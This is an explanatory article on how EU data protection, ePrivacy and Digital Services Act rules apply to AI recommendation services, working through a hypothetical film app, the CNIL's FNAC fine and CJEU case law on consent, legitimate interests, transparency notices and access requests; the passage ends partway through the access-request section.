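# Personal data in AI recommendation services: the legal duties of disclosure, consent, deletion and breach notification

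## What data a recommendation service holds and which laws govern it

A recommender system is software that chooses or orders the items a person sees, such as films on a streaming home page, products in an online shop, posts in a social feed or vacancies on a jobs site. Companies use these systems because large catalogues are hard to browse unaided. Many of the systems learn from records of what people have watched, clicked and bought. In the European Union, the main law on such records is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Two other laws also affect these services. The ePrivacy Directive covers storing and reading information on a user's device, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms.

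The GDPR obliges a company to tell people how it uses their data, to have a legal ground for the use, to delete data in defined cases and to report certain security breaches. These duties apply wherever the company keeps the data, and a recommendation service keeps it in many places. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's data protection authorities agree guidance and settle disputes, raises concerns in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) about the accuracy and transparency of what platforms infer about people and about how they combine personal data. After a public consultation, the board also accepted in its consultation report (2026) that not every recommender system poses risks. The risk depends largely on what a given system stores.

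### One user's data, step by step

Suppose a company runs an app that rents out films and sells goods. The app has 2 million accounts and records an average of 300 events a month for each, such as a film opened, a trailer abandoned after ten seconds, a search, a rating or a purchase. The company keeps these records for 24 months, so at any time it holds 2,000,000 × 300 × 24 = 14.4 billion events, or an average of 7,200 per user. Once a week it retrains its recommendation model from scratch on all the stored events, which takes a day. About 100 users a day ask the company to delete their data, so about 700 requests arrive between one training run and the next.

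Marta is one of the 2 million. The app on her phone records each tap with the time and an identifier for her account or device, then sends the record to the company's servers. Some of the app's code may come from other firms. Any cookie, app component or similar tool that stores or reads information on a device is a tracker, and the ePrivacy rules apply to it even before any data reach a server.

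The server stores these events in the interaction log, a record of a user's views, clicks, searches, ratings and purchases. One row might hold an account number, a film number, a start time of 21:14 on a Tuesday and a stop time twelve minutes later. A single row reveals very little, but seven thousand of them can show when the user goes to bed, which weeks they spent at home ill and whether small children live in the house.

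The company's software then computes Marta's interests from the log as scored labels, such as "fond of slow crime dramas" or "probably a parent". She never supplied these labels, and some will be wrong. Some may also fall into the special categories that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as data on health, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation. The EDPB's 2025 draft of the same guidelines gives the example of a company that infers religious belief from visits to places of worship or purchases of particular foods. Citing the EU's Court of Justice, the board adds that the stricter rules apply whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it.

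People can read an interest label, but an embedding is a list of numbers, often a hundred or more, that represents Marta in the model. Every film has a list of the same length. The model scores a film for her by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the lists had only two numbers and Marta's were (0.9, 0.1), a heist film at (0.8, 0.3) would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and a romance at (0.2, 0.9) would score 0.27. Training sets these numbers, and no engineer picks them or decides what they mean. It starts from random values and goes through the log repeatedly, adjusting Marta's list and the films' lists slightly so that the films she watched score higher and the ones she passed over score lower.

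The trained model consists of all these lists and any other numbers the scoring uses. Each viewing changes both the viewer's list and the film's, so a film's numbers depend on everyone who has watched it.

When Marta opens the app, the servers score thousands of films and send the top few dozen to her phone, in ranked order. This list is a new piece of data about her. The company also stores the list, because it needs to know which films she saw there and ignored, and uses it to train the next week's model.

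By this point, copies of the data exist outside the live log. A company that buys its recommender from a vendor may send the vendor events as they happen, and an analytics firm may receive the same stream. Administrators make back-ups, each holding the log as it stood on a particular night. Engineers keep old training sets and earlier versions of the model in case a new one performs badly. Deleting a row from the live log does not by itself change any of these.

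### How one person's data shape another person's list

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's choices from other people's behaviour. For example, Ben has watched *Alien* and *Solaris*, Marta has watched *Alien*, *Solaris* and *Stalker*, and Chloe has watched *Alien* and *Paddington*. A simple method for choosing Ben's next film counts how many films each of the others has in common with him, then gives that number of points to each of their films that he has not seen. Marta has two in common with Ben, so *Stalker* gets 2 points. Chloe has one, so *Paddington* gets 1, and Ben sees *Stalker* recommended first. Without Marta's records, *Stalker* gets no points and *Paddington* moves to the top, even though Ben's own records are unchanged.

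Among 2 million users, one person's data usually has a tiny effect on another person's list, though the effect is largest for obscure films with few viewers. Even a small effect makes it harder to apply rights that the law gives to each person separately. If Marta refuses to let the company use her history, Ben's list may change. If she has her rows deleted, the film embeddings already trained on them stay the same until someone retrains the model.

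A bestseller list involves much less personal data. The EDPB draft gives the example of an online shop that shows every visitor its bestselling products first. Because the shop uses nothing about the visitor, the board concludes that the recommendation process involves no personal data. This is clearly right about the visitor, but perhaps a little generous about the sales totals, since they are calculated from individual orders, which are personal data. Still, the shop already holds those orders for delivery and accounts, and a total over thousands of buyers identifies none of them. Other lists fall in between and use a little personal data, such as films popular in Marta's country or films similar to the one she has open.

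### Personal data and the companies responsible for them

Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". That phrase contains two tests, which the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from July, treat separately.

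First, the information has to relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. Marta's viewing history relates to her by its content. On the board's reading, her embedding relates to her by its purpose, because the company keeps it to decide what to show her, even though nobody could put into words what it describes. Second, the person has to be identifiable. For the board, this means that someone can distinguish her from others, by means they are reasonably likely to use, in a way that allows them to treat her differently. A personalised service can hardly dispute this, because its product depends on treating each user differently. The interaction log, the derived interests, the user embedding and the stored ranked lists are therefore all personal data. It is harder to decide whether the parts of the model shared across users, such as the film embeddings, are personal data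 too.

Removing names from the log is unlikely to make it anonymous. The EDPB proposes three criteria for anonymous data: nobody should be able to isolate an individual's record, link it with other data or use it to draw inferences about the individual. Data that meet all three are safely anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. The log also has many attributes and fine detail, with 7,200 timed events for each user, and the board observes that re-identification tends to succeed against record-level data of this kind.

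Search records raised the same problem in 2026, when the European Commission was deciding which data Alphabet must share with rival search engines. In comments that its chair, Talus (2026), sent to the Commission, the board insisted that the GDPR still applies fully to the personal data in ranking, query, click and view data. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the board called the click data highly unique. People type things into a search engine that they would never reveal to a film app, but a record of film clicks, like a search history, is a long personal sequence that few other people are likely to match.

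The same data can be personal for one company and anonymous for another. If only the film company can connect account 48213 with Marta, a stranger who sees the rows may have no realistic way of finding her. Whether an outside vendor can treat the data as anonymous depends on its role. Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it has the main duties. A processor handles personal data on a controller's instructions. In an EDPB example, a retailer sends extracts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The records are personal data for the agency too, because it works on behalf of the retailer, which can identify the customers. The EDPB would treat an independent research institute differently. If a hospital sends the institute patient extracts without identifying details, and the institute sets its own purposes, whether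 they are personal data for the institute depends on whether it could identify anyone itself.

The EDPB considers a platform the controller for the personal data in any recommender system it decides to build into its service, even if it buys the system from a vendor. The vendor is a processor while it only ranks films for the app. If it also uses Marta's history to improve the product it sells to other shops, it is pursuing its own purpose and arguably becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties to people who have probably never heard of it.

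Profiling is the automated use of personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", which includes predicting that person's preferences, interests or behaviour. The EDPB draft classes analysing behaviour to make predictions as profiling, so the derived interests, the embedding and a ranking that uses them all involve profiling, while a bestseller list does not.

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out principles that apply to every use of personal data, whatever its legal ground. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The film company has Marta's address because it delivers parcels to her, and it cannot simply feed the address into the model as a clue to her income. Data minimisation restricts the company to the data that its purpose requires.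 To rank films, it may not need a record of every trailer that someone abandoned after ten seconds. Storage limitation allows the company to keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of months, so the company must be able to justify keeping data for 24 months rather than, say, six. These principles all depend on the purpose, and they are very hard to apply when a company describes its purpose as "improving our services", because almost any data, kept for almost any time, might improve a service.

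### What each of the three EU laws adds

The GDPR applies to personal data at every stage, from Marta's phone to the last back-up. Under Article 3, it also binds companies established outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A company whose recommender system logs what people in the EU watch is likely to do both.

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 is narrower and protects the device. A company generally needs Marta's consent before it stores information on her phone or reads information from it, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service she has asked for. This rule applies even to information that is not personal, and regardless of which legal ground the GDPR would allow for using the data later. A company may therefore have a valid ground under the GDPR for ranking films by viewing history and still break the law through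 the way its app gathered that history.

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the recommender system itself. Article 27 requires an online platform to explain in its terms of service the main parameters that decide what it recommends, and to let users switch between options if it offers several. Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not use profiling. The European Commission designates a service as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

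The DSA treats a service as an online platform only if it stores information at its users' request and disseminates it to the public, so some recommendation services do not qualify. If outside sellers list their goods on the example app, the app is probably an online platform, and Article 27 applies unless the company is small enough for the exemption in Article 19. Article 27 does not apply if the company offers only its own films and stock, however complex its recommendation model is. In either case, the app's 2 million accounts put it far below the threshold for Article 38.

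Where the DSA applies, Article 2 leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive intact. The EDPB draft therefore rejects the view that the DSA is a special law displacing the general rules on personal data. Authorities have to apply the three laws together, in a compatible way. A platform that publishes the main parameters of its recommender system under Article 27 of the DSA still has to give users the information the GDPR requires, and it still needs a legal ground for the profiling.

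Parts of this framework may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the tracker rules and incident reporting. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026). Their position keeps the present definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament should follow in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The institutions can begin to negotiate a final text only after that, so the existing duties apply in full for now.

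## Deciding whether recommendations need the user's consent

A company that ranks films by what people have watched has to know whether it may do so without their consent. Under EU law this depends on four questions, ordered by the data's path from the phone to the finished list. The company needs a good answer to every question to go ahead without consent.

1. Does the service store or read anything on the user's device beyond what the user's own request strictly needs?
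2. Which ground in Article 6 of the GDPR covers the use: contract, legitimate interests or consent?
3. Do the data contain or reveal special-category data?
4. Could the recommendation itself be a decision that seriously affects the person, as a job or housing offer might?

Showing recommendations and training the model are separate purposes, so the company has to answer the questions for each. Ranking films for Marta uses her records to serve her, while training on them mostly serves other people. She may want the ranking but object to the training, and a legal ground that covers one may not cover the other.

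### Reading data from the phone: the FNAC case

The tracker rule in Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive does not require consent for trackers that a network needs solely to carry a message, or for those strictly necessary for an online service the user has expressly requested, such as a cookie that keeps Marta logged in. FNAC, a French chain that sells books and electronics, argued that product recommendations are also part of the requested service.

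The case began with a complaint that the Vienna privacy group noyb filed in September 2023. According to noyb (2026), the FNAC app passed users' data to other companies as soon as users opened it and gave them no chance to prevent this. The group filed similar complaints that month against the property app SeLoger and the fitness app MyFitnessPal.

The French data protection authority ordered an inspection that December, and on 6 March 2024 its staff downloaded the app and behaved like new users. Rijo (2026), in *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent*, gives a translation of the banner they saw. FNAC described some cookies as necessary for the app to work well and to provide "the best possible recommendations", and said it also used them to analyse performance and secure transactions. It told users that if they refused by clicking "Continue without accepting",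 "these cookies will still be set".

The inspectors clicked the button and watched the traffic. The app, which about 37,400 people used each day, kept sending requests to an outside domain, with an identifier that FNAC had assigned to the user and details such as the products viewed. The published decision conceals the recipient's name, but PURR's *La CNIL se penche sur FNAC/Darty* (2026), a campaign group's report of the later hearing, identifies the software as belonging to Early Birds, a recommendation vendor. According to the CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*, FNAC used the data to train its recommendation algorithm and to suggest similar products, as well as accessories and other complements to what a customer had viewed or bought.

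FNAC did not dispute that its app read and wrote data on phones after users refused consent, but argued that it had never needed consent. PURR reports that at the hearing on 1 October 2026, FNAC compared its recommendations to the shelves of a shop. FNAC said that people who install the app, open it and accept the terms want the experience of the shop, and so expressly ask for recommendations. It argued that basic personalisation has no advertising purpose and does what shop staff do when they arrange the aisles and end-of-aisle displays.

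The rapporteur, the official who puts the case to the authority's sanctions committee, used the comparison with a shop to argue against the company. Showing only products related to a search is like choosing an aisle, and suggesting a charger to someone looking at a phone draws on the retailer's knowledge of its trade. Neither needs personal data, but recommendations based on past purchases do, and FNAC already asked for consent for its more advanced personalisation. This distinction seems right, because shops don't rearrange their shelves for each customer and would have to recognise each one to do so.

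In its published reasons, the CNIL's committee found that the requests did not serve to carry a communication and were not strictly necessary for a service that users had expressly requested, so FNAC needed prior consent to make them. The CNIL applied this to both training the algorithm and displaying products. Training is surely further from the exemption than display, because users do not request it when they use a shopping app.

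On 22 October 2026 the committee fined two companies a total of €7 million: €6 million for FNAC Darty Participations et Services, the parent company, and €1 million for FNAC Direct, which runs the website and app. The rapporteur had proposed €10 million and no further order, since FNAC had retired the tool at the end of 2024. The committee chose a lower fine but ordered the companies to show within one month that their new tool obtains consent where necessary, or pay €10,000 for each day of delay.

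FNAC had also told the committee that it left out the consent request to spare users consent fatigue. The committee observed that FNAC's turnover had risen even after it gave up the tool. Turnover has many causes, so this proves little about the recommendations' value, but it makes them harder to describe as strictly necessary.

The case concerned a retailer suggesting its own stock in its own app. A lawyer for noyb presents the outcome as a ruling on personalised advertising, but the facts were closer to ordinary recommendation, which makes the decision relevant to many more services. Some of these services may still be able to argue that their situation is different. The CNIL justified the fine partly by settled case law on trackers for "personalisation and commercial targeting". A streaming service with a flat monthly fee could reply that its suggestions sell nothing, and an app that exists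 only to suggest films could argue that its users have expressly requested suggestions.

The decision also does not settle what a company may do with data that it holds only on its servers. The committee applied Article 82 of the French Data Protection Act, which implements the ePrivacy rule in French law, and found that the breach lay in how the data left the phone. When Marta rents a film, her phone has to send the order and the company has to keep it for its accounts. If the company later ranks films using those orders, it does not need to read anything more from her phone. But it can learn how long she paused over a poster only if the app measures the pause and reports it, which looks much more like what FNAC did.

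Her account identifier falls between these cases. The phone stores it to keep her logged in, which is exempt. If the app also attaches it to every event so that the company can build her profile, the company is using it for two purposes, only one of which is exempt. The FNAC decision does not settle whether the profiling use needs consent when the events go only to the company's own servers.

Processing data on a server still needs a legal basis under the GDPR. The CNIL's *Transfer of data to a social network for advertising purposes* (2026) describes a company that had sent its loyalty-programme members' email addresses or phone numbers to a social network since February 2018, so that the network could show them targeted advertisements. The CNIL judged the transfer under Article 6 of the GDPR, found no valid consent and fined the company €3.5 million. Article 6 also applies to the film app,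 but the outcome may differ because sending customers' details to another firm for advertising is more intrusive than ranking one's own catalogue.

### Contract, legitimate interests or consent

Article 6 lists six grounds. Legal obligation, vital interests and public task hardly ever suit a commercial recommender system, which leaves contract, legitimate interests and consent.

Companies like the contract ground because it doesn't require them to ask users for consent or to balance interests. Its limits come mainly from *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), a July 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta collecting data about Facebook users from its other services and from outside websites and apps, and linking it to their Facebook accounts. A German court asked the CJEU whether Meta could justify this as necessary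 to perform its contract with users, given that it offered them personalised content.

Under the Court's strict test, the use of the data must be "objectively indispensable for a purpose that is integral to the contractual obligation", and the company must be able to show why it cannot deliver the main thing it promised without that use. It is irrelevant that the contract mentions the use or that the use is helpful. The company cannot rely on this ground if a workable and less intrusive alternative exists. If a contract bundles several services that could run independently, the company must pass the test for each one.

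The CJEU acknowledged that personalised content is useful to people because it shows them largely what interests them. But it did not appear necessary to perform Meta's contract with users, since Meta could offer them an equivalent social network without it. The Court left the German court to verify this. According to the National Law Review's *What kinds of processing are necessary for the performance or conclusion*, the passage is unusual because the Court normally treats the facts of a case purely as context, and here it gave an opinion on them. The passage is therefore strong guidance about Facebook, but not a rule for every recommender system.

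For the film app, though, this reasoning seems to rule out relying on the contract, because Marta pays to rent films and could rent them from an alphabetical catalogue. A club that sends its members one film a week, chosen from their ratings, is in a better position because its members pay for the personal choice. But even the club would struggle to justify training a model under the contract. It needs ratings from many members to train the model, but not Marta's in particular. There would be no model if every member's ratings were left out, but the ground concerns what is necessary for the contract with each person, and Marta's contract can go ahead without her ratings in the training set.

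Legitimate interests are a more flexible ground. The company must pursue a legitimate interest and need the data for it, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. According to the law firm William Fry, Meta moved its behavioural advertising to this ground in April 2023, after the Irish authority rejected the contract ground. Three months later, the CJEU ruled out legitimate interests for Facebook's personalised advertising. It held that direct marketing can be a legitimate interest, but that users cannot reasonably expect such advertising without their consent, even on a free service, so their rights prevail. The Court did not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could justify processing on Meta's scale.

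A film service has good arguments that its case differs from Meta's. Meta monitored a large part, if not almost all, of its users' online lives, whereas the film app uses what people do in the app. The Court drew this distinction. It wanted separate consent for data from outside Facebook partly because users could not reasonably expect the network to use data "other than those relating to their conduct within the social network". By implication, they can expect it to use data about what they do there. People have long known that film services keep track of what they watch, and many would be annoyed if the services stopped.

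A commercial interest can also be legitimate as long as it is lawful, as the Court held in October 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had supplied members' data to sponsors for payment (C-621/22). The DSA arguably supports the view that profiled feeds don't always need consent, because the non-profiled option in Article 38 would be an odd remedy if people already had to opt in to every profiled feed. This argument is weaker, because people who have consented also need a way to change their minds.

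The main evidence against relying on legitimate interests is the Irish Data Protection Commission's decision against LinkedIn. In October 2024 the Commission fined the company €310 million over behavioural analysis and targeted advertising. LinkedIn could not rely on consent for data from third parties, because members had not given it freely or with adequate information. It could not rely on contract for the data it had gathered itself. Nor could it rely on legitimate interests for those data, because members' rights outweighed the company's interests. A company therefore cannot assume that legitimate interests cover data from its own service. But the decision concerned advertising, and the Commission did not decide whether LinkedIn could rely on legitimate interests to rank posts or vacancies.

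### The three-step test on the example app

The film company's interest is in helping people find films they will like, so that it rents out more films. This interest is lawful and specific, and the company has to tell users about it when it collects the data.

Next, the company has to need the data. The CJEU asks whether a company could reasonably achieve its interest "just as effectively" by less restrictive means, and an engineer can partly measure this. Suppose the company checks how often the film a person rents next was among its top ten suggestions. The figure is 12% for a bestseller list, 29% for a model trained on six months of events, and 30% for a model trained on 24 months. The gap between 12% and 29% is good evidence that the company needs some personal history. The other 18 months of records are much harder to justify, because they add 5,400 events per user, or 10.8 billion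 in total, for one more percentage point. The word "reasonably" and the principle of data minimisation both weigh against arguing that 29% is not "just as effective" as 30%. The company can run the same comparison for each kind of event and drop those that add little.

The balance then depends on what people reasonably expect, the scale of the use and its effect on them. Someone who has rented three heist films expects to be shown another, but probably does not expect an order for nappies in the shop to bring up cartoons on the home screen. Children's accounts need more caution because the Court requires particular attention to children at this step. Offering an easy and effective way to switch personalisation off strengthens the company's case. The EDPB holds that a platform should stop collecting and using data to profile a person while the DSA's non-profiled option is active, and a smaller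 service would do well to follow the same rule.

On these facts, ranking films by six months of film history probably passes. Adding shop orders is doubtful. Using Marta's history to improve the product the vendor sells to other shops probably fails, because she has no reason to expect it.

The assessment is slightly different for training. The model needs records from many people, but it does not need their names or addresses, and the company can replace account numbers with random codes. Marta's viewings helped to place *Stalker* near *Solaris*, but nobody treats her differently as a result, so the effect on her is also slight. However, her part in the training is harder to undo. Article 21 of the GDPR gives her a right to object to uses that rely on legitimate interests. If she objects, the company can stop ranking by her profile at once, but her influence on the film embeddings lasts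 until the next weekly retraining. A company that only updates its old model, without retraining from scratch, would have a weaker case for relying on legitimate interests.

If a company cannot rely on legitimate interests, it has to ask for consent, which is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must be able to refuse without giving up the service, so the CJEU requires the company to offer an equivalent alternative without the processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Where the tracker rule already requires consent to collect certain events, a company gains little by claiming legitimate interests for their later use, because it cannot lawfully collect them from people who refuse.

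### Data that reveal health, religion or sexuality

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using special-category data unless one of its exceptions applies, and neither contract nor legitimate interests is among them. For a recommendation service, the realistic exception is explicit consent. A service that uses such data may therefore still need explicit consent, even if it has another valid legal basis under Article 6.

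In the Meta case the CJEU held that the prohibition applies whenever the processing "allows information falling within one of those categories to be revealed", about the user or anyone else. A visit to a website can be enough, even if the visitor enters no information. Companies cannot rely on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public, because someone who visits a site does not intend to tell the public about it.

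The Court also ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. This could matter a great deal for interaction logs such as Marta's, whose 7,200 events might well include a sensitive item. But the film app's events arrive one at a time, each with a product number, so the company can filter out sensitive products before the events reach the training set. A company that collects browsing data as an undivided stream does not have this defence.

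It is still hard to say which events are sensitive. In October 2024 the Court held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else (C-21/23). An order for such a medicine in the app's shop would therefore fall under Article 9. Films reveal less, because people watch documentaries about illnesses they do not have and dramas about religions they do not follow. If every such viewing counted, nearly every long viewing history would need explicit consent, and the Court did leave national judges to decide whether particular data "actually allow" the sensitive information to be revealed. A long run of similar choices reveals more than one film, and Article 9 plainly covers a stored label such as "probably Catholic".

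Embeddings are the hardest case. No number in Marta's list stands for religion, but an analyst who knew the religion of a few thousand users could perhaps train a second model to predict it from their embeddings. It is unsettled whether an embedding "allows" the information to be revealed when nobody has tried this. A cautious company can run the test itself, but it would need a lawful way to obtain the religious data.

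Recommendations that outside sellers pay to place are advertisements, and Article 26(3) of the DSA forbids online platforms to target advertisements by profiling with special-category data. According to the EDPB, this ban applies even where the platform has a valid ground under Article 6 of the GDPR and a valid exception under Article 9, such as the user's explicit consent.

### Job and housing recommendations as decisions

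Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A film suggestion has no such effect, but recommendations of jobs or flats to rent may come much closer to having one.

The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21). A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law. The agency would owe her no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

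The same reasoning applies to many rankings of job applicants. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 applications that the software puts first, the software has in effect rejected the other 380 people, however carefully the recruiter reads those 20. The position is less clear when a site recommends vacancies to a jobseeker. A poor recommendation wastes some of her time if she can find every vacancy with a simple search, but if most vacancies reach people only through the feed, she may never hear of a job she would have got. The EDPB considers that showing particular content through a recommender system may be a "decision", notably where the consequences for people can be serious, so the answer depends on the facts of each service.

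If Article 22 applies, the company cannot rely on legitimate interests. The person must have given explicit consent, or the decision must be authorised by law or necessary for a contract with that person. If the company relies on consent or a contract, it must also let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. These rules apply to showing recommendations, not to training a model, because training involves no decision about an individual. However, a model trained on biased hiring records will produce biased rankings.

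### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, disagree about trackers. The Commission proposed moving the rules on them into the GDPR and requiring websites to respect automatic browser signals, so that people could state their choice once. Makers of large browsers would have had four years to provide the signals. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council removed both proposals and kept the consent rule in Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive.

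The Council would define the exemptions more clearly. They include anonymous audience measurement by the service itself, technical security, and the measurement of advertisements that relate only to the content on display. Personalised recommendations are not listed, but the exemption for a service that the user expressly requests would cover the service's functions, and a retailer in FNAC's position would surely argue that recommendations are one of them. The Council would also require companies to let users refuse with one click, and would bar them from asking again for the same purpose for at least four months, rather than the six the Commission had proposed. Member states would have 24 months to put the rules into national law.

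The two institutions are closer on AI training. Both the Commission's draft (Article 88c) and the Council's (Article 88 bis) would write into the GDPR that a company may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate an AI system. This would probably cover recommendation models, since the EU's AI Act lists recommendations among the typical outputs of an AI system. Because the wording covers operation as well as development, it could apply both to training the film company's model and to using it to rank films.

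The balancing of interests would remain, so the film company would still have to justify its 24 months of records. The texts differ on people's right to object. The Commission's draft makes it unconditional, while the Council's text, in Cornelißen's summary, applies safeguards and the existing Article 21 right to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. The Council's version would cover more processing but might protect people less, because a company can override an ordinary Article 21 objection if it has compelling reasons.

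The Council's text also has a narrow exception for special-category data that enter training data incidentally. A company could not collect them on purpose and would have to delete any it found. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. This exception might help a company whose logs contain a few revealing purchases, but it would hardly help one that deliberately computes religious or medical interests. Under either text, a company would still need the consent required by the tracker rule to train on events that its app had read from a phone.

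## Telling people how their data shape what they see

A valid legal ground lets the film company use Marta's history, but EU law still requires the company to tell her how it uses that history. Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR require the company to give her a notice when it obtains her data. If the app is an online platform, Article 27 of the DSA requires the company to publish the main parameters of its ranking in its terms of service. If Marta asks what the company holds about her, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to an answer about her own data, not just about users in general.

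The GDPR duties apply to every controller, however small. A vendor that only ranks films on the company's instructions does not have to inform Marta, but it does have to help the company answer her requests. If the vendor also uses her history to improve its own product, it has to inform her itself, no later than a month after getting the data.

Article 27 exempts online platforms with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the very large platforms and ChatGPT to the very large search engines, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026). Services have four months from designation to comply, so the extra duties, such as offering an option not based on profiling, apply to these three from December 2026.

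Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data, so an app that logs taps from its first launch has to show the notice at first launch. A link deep in the settings menu comes too late for someone who has already browsed for ten minutes. The EDPB draft contrasts this with the DSA's rule on advertisements, under which a platform explains each advertisement as it appears, by which time the profiling behind it may already have happened.

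### A notice for the film app

Article 13 covers data that a company collects from the person concerned, and Article 14 covers data from anywhere else. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that data a company generates itself come under Article 14. The label "probably a parent" therefore falls under Article 14, because the company produced it from Marta's taps. Article 14 also requires the company to disclose the categories and source of the data, which Article 13 does not. This extra duty makes sense because people know what they have typed in, such as an address, but not which labels a company has computed. The company has up to a month to give the Article 14 information, but one notice at the start can cover both articles.

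The table compares a vague notice with a specific one. In this example, the company relies on legitimate interests for ranking and training, and it buys its ranking from an American vendor.

| Vague notice | Specific notice | Legal element of the specific notice |
|---|---|---|
| We and our affiliates care about your privacy. | Example Films Ltd, 1 Example Street, Dublin, runs this app. Our data protection officer is at the same address. | Identity and contact details: Article 13(1)(a) and (b) |
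| We process usage data to improve our services. | We record the films you open, rent and rate and the searches you make. We use this record to choose and order the films you see. | Purpose of ranking: Article 13(1)(c) |
| (No equivalent) | Once a week we also use it to train the model that orders films for all our customers. | Purpose of training: Article 13(1)(c) |
| We may personalise your experience. | From this record our software works out your likely interests, such as "fond of crime dramas", and a list of numbers that represents your taste. | Categories and source of generated data: Article 14(1)(d) and (2)(f) |
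| We process data where the law allows. | We do this because we have a legitimate interest in helping customers find films to rent. We measure how long you pause over a film only if you agree, and you can change your mind in Settings. | Legal ground, interest pursued and withdrawal of consent: Article 13(1)(c) and (d), and (2)(c) |
| We may share data globally with partners, with appropriate safeguards. | Example Ranking Inc., in the United States, receives the record and ranks films for us. It has signed the European Commission's standard contract clauses. Ask us for a copy. | Recipients and transfers: Article 13(1)(e) and (f) |
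| We keep data for as long as our business requires. | We delete each event 24 months after we record it. | Retention: Article 13(2)(a) |
| Some data may be necessary. | You have to give us payment details to rent a film. Ratings are optional. | Whether people must supply data: Article 13(2)(e) |
| You have rights under applicable law. | You can ask us for a copy of your data, have them corrected or deleted, limit their use and, in some cases, move them to another service. You can complain to a data protection authority. | Rights and complaints: Article 13(2)(b) and (d) |
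| (No equivalent) | You can object to our using your history for ranking or for training. Tap here. | Right to object, set apart from the rest: Article 21(4) |

Several of the vague sentences imitate what Spotify sent people who asked for their data in 2021 and 2022. The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, criticised that text in its *Final decision under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2023). Spotify had sorted its purposes, recipients and sources under headings such as "user data" and "use data" without explaining what each heading included, so users could not tell which data went to whom, or why. Spotify also told them that it kept data for 90 days by default, or longer if it had a legitimate business reason, and that it "usually" kept streaming history for the life of the account. Users could not work out from this how long Spotify would keep their own data.

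That decision concerned access requests, but the clarity rule in Article 12 also covers notices, so the same phrases would be risky in them. However, IMY accepted that a standardised service may give every user the same text, provided each user can easily see which parts apply. A sentence that begins "If you pay by invoice" makes this clear enough.

Ten rows are a lot to read on a phone. Under the EDPB draft, a company can put GDPR information in a privacy policy one click away, so the film company could show the purposes, the inferred interests and the right to object on the first screen and link to the rest. It should also check that the notice is true. The retention sentence is accurate only if back-ups and old training sets are deleted on the same schedule. If they are kept longer, the notice must also give their retention periods. An accurate notice does not justify the use it describes,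 so the company could explain its 24-month retention period accurately and still be keeping the data for too long.

### The ranking parameters in a platform's terms

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to an app where outside sellers list goods, unless the company running it qualifies for the small-business exemption. The app's terms must state in plain language the main criteria used to rank items, why some criteria count more than others, and any options users have for changing them. Users must be able to reach those options from the part of the screen where the ranking appears.

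The terms could explain that a customer's rentals in the last few weeks count most, because they best predict the next rental, followed by what customers with similar histories rented and then by how new a film is. A model built on embeddings does not store this ranking, but engineers can estimate it by removing one input at a time and checking how often the next film a person rents is still among the top ten suggestions. If that rate falls from 30% to 12% without viewing histories, but only to 28% without release dates, the company has good evidence for the order in its terms.

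Article 27 covers criteria that the GDPR notice can leave out because they do not involve personal data. Suppose the shop places goods nearer the top when the company earns a higher commission on them. The commission is not information about Marta, but the terms have to mention it if it is one of the most significant criteria. Article 27 also requires an explanation of a bestseller list, even though the list involves no profiling of the visitor. However, the terms are the same for all 2 million users, so Marta cannot learn from them what the company has inferred about her.

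### What an access answer has to contain

For that she needs Article 15. The company has one month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex or it has received many. The first copy is free, and if she asks electronically, it has to come in a commonly used electronic format. For the film app, a full answer would include:

- The interaction log, with all of the roughly 7,200 events that the company still holds and an explanation of each column. The ranked lists that it stored belong here too.
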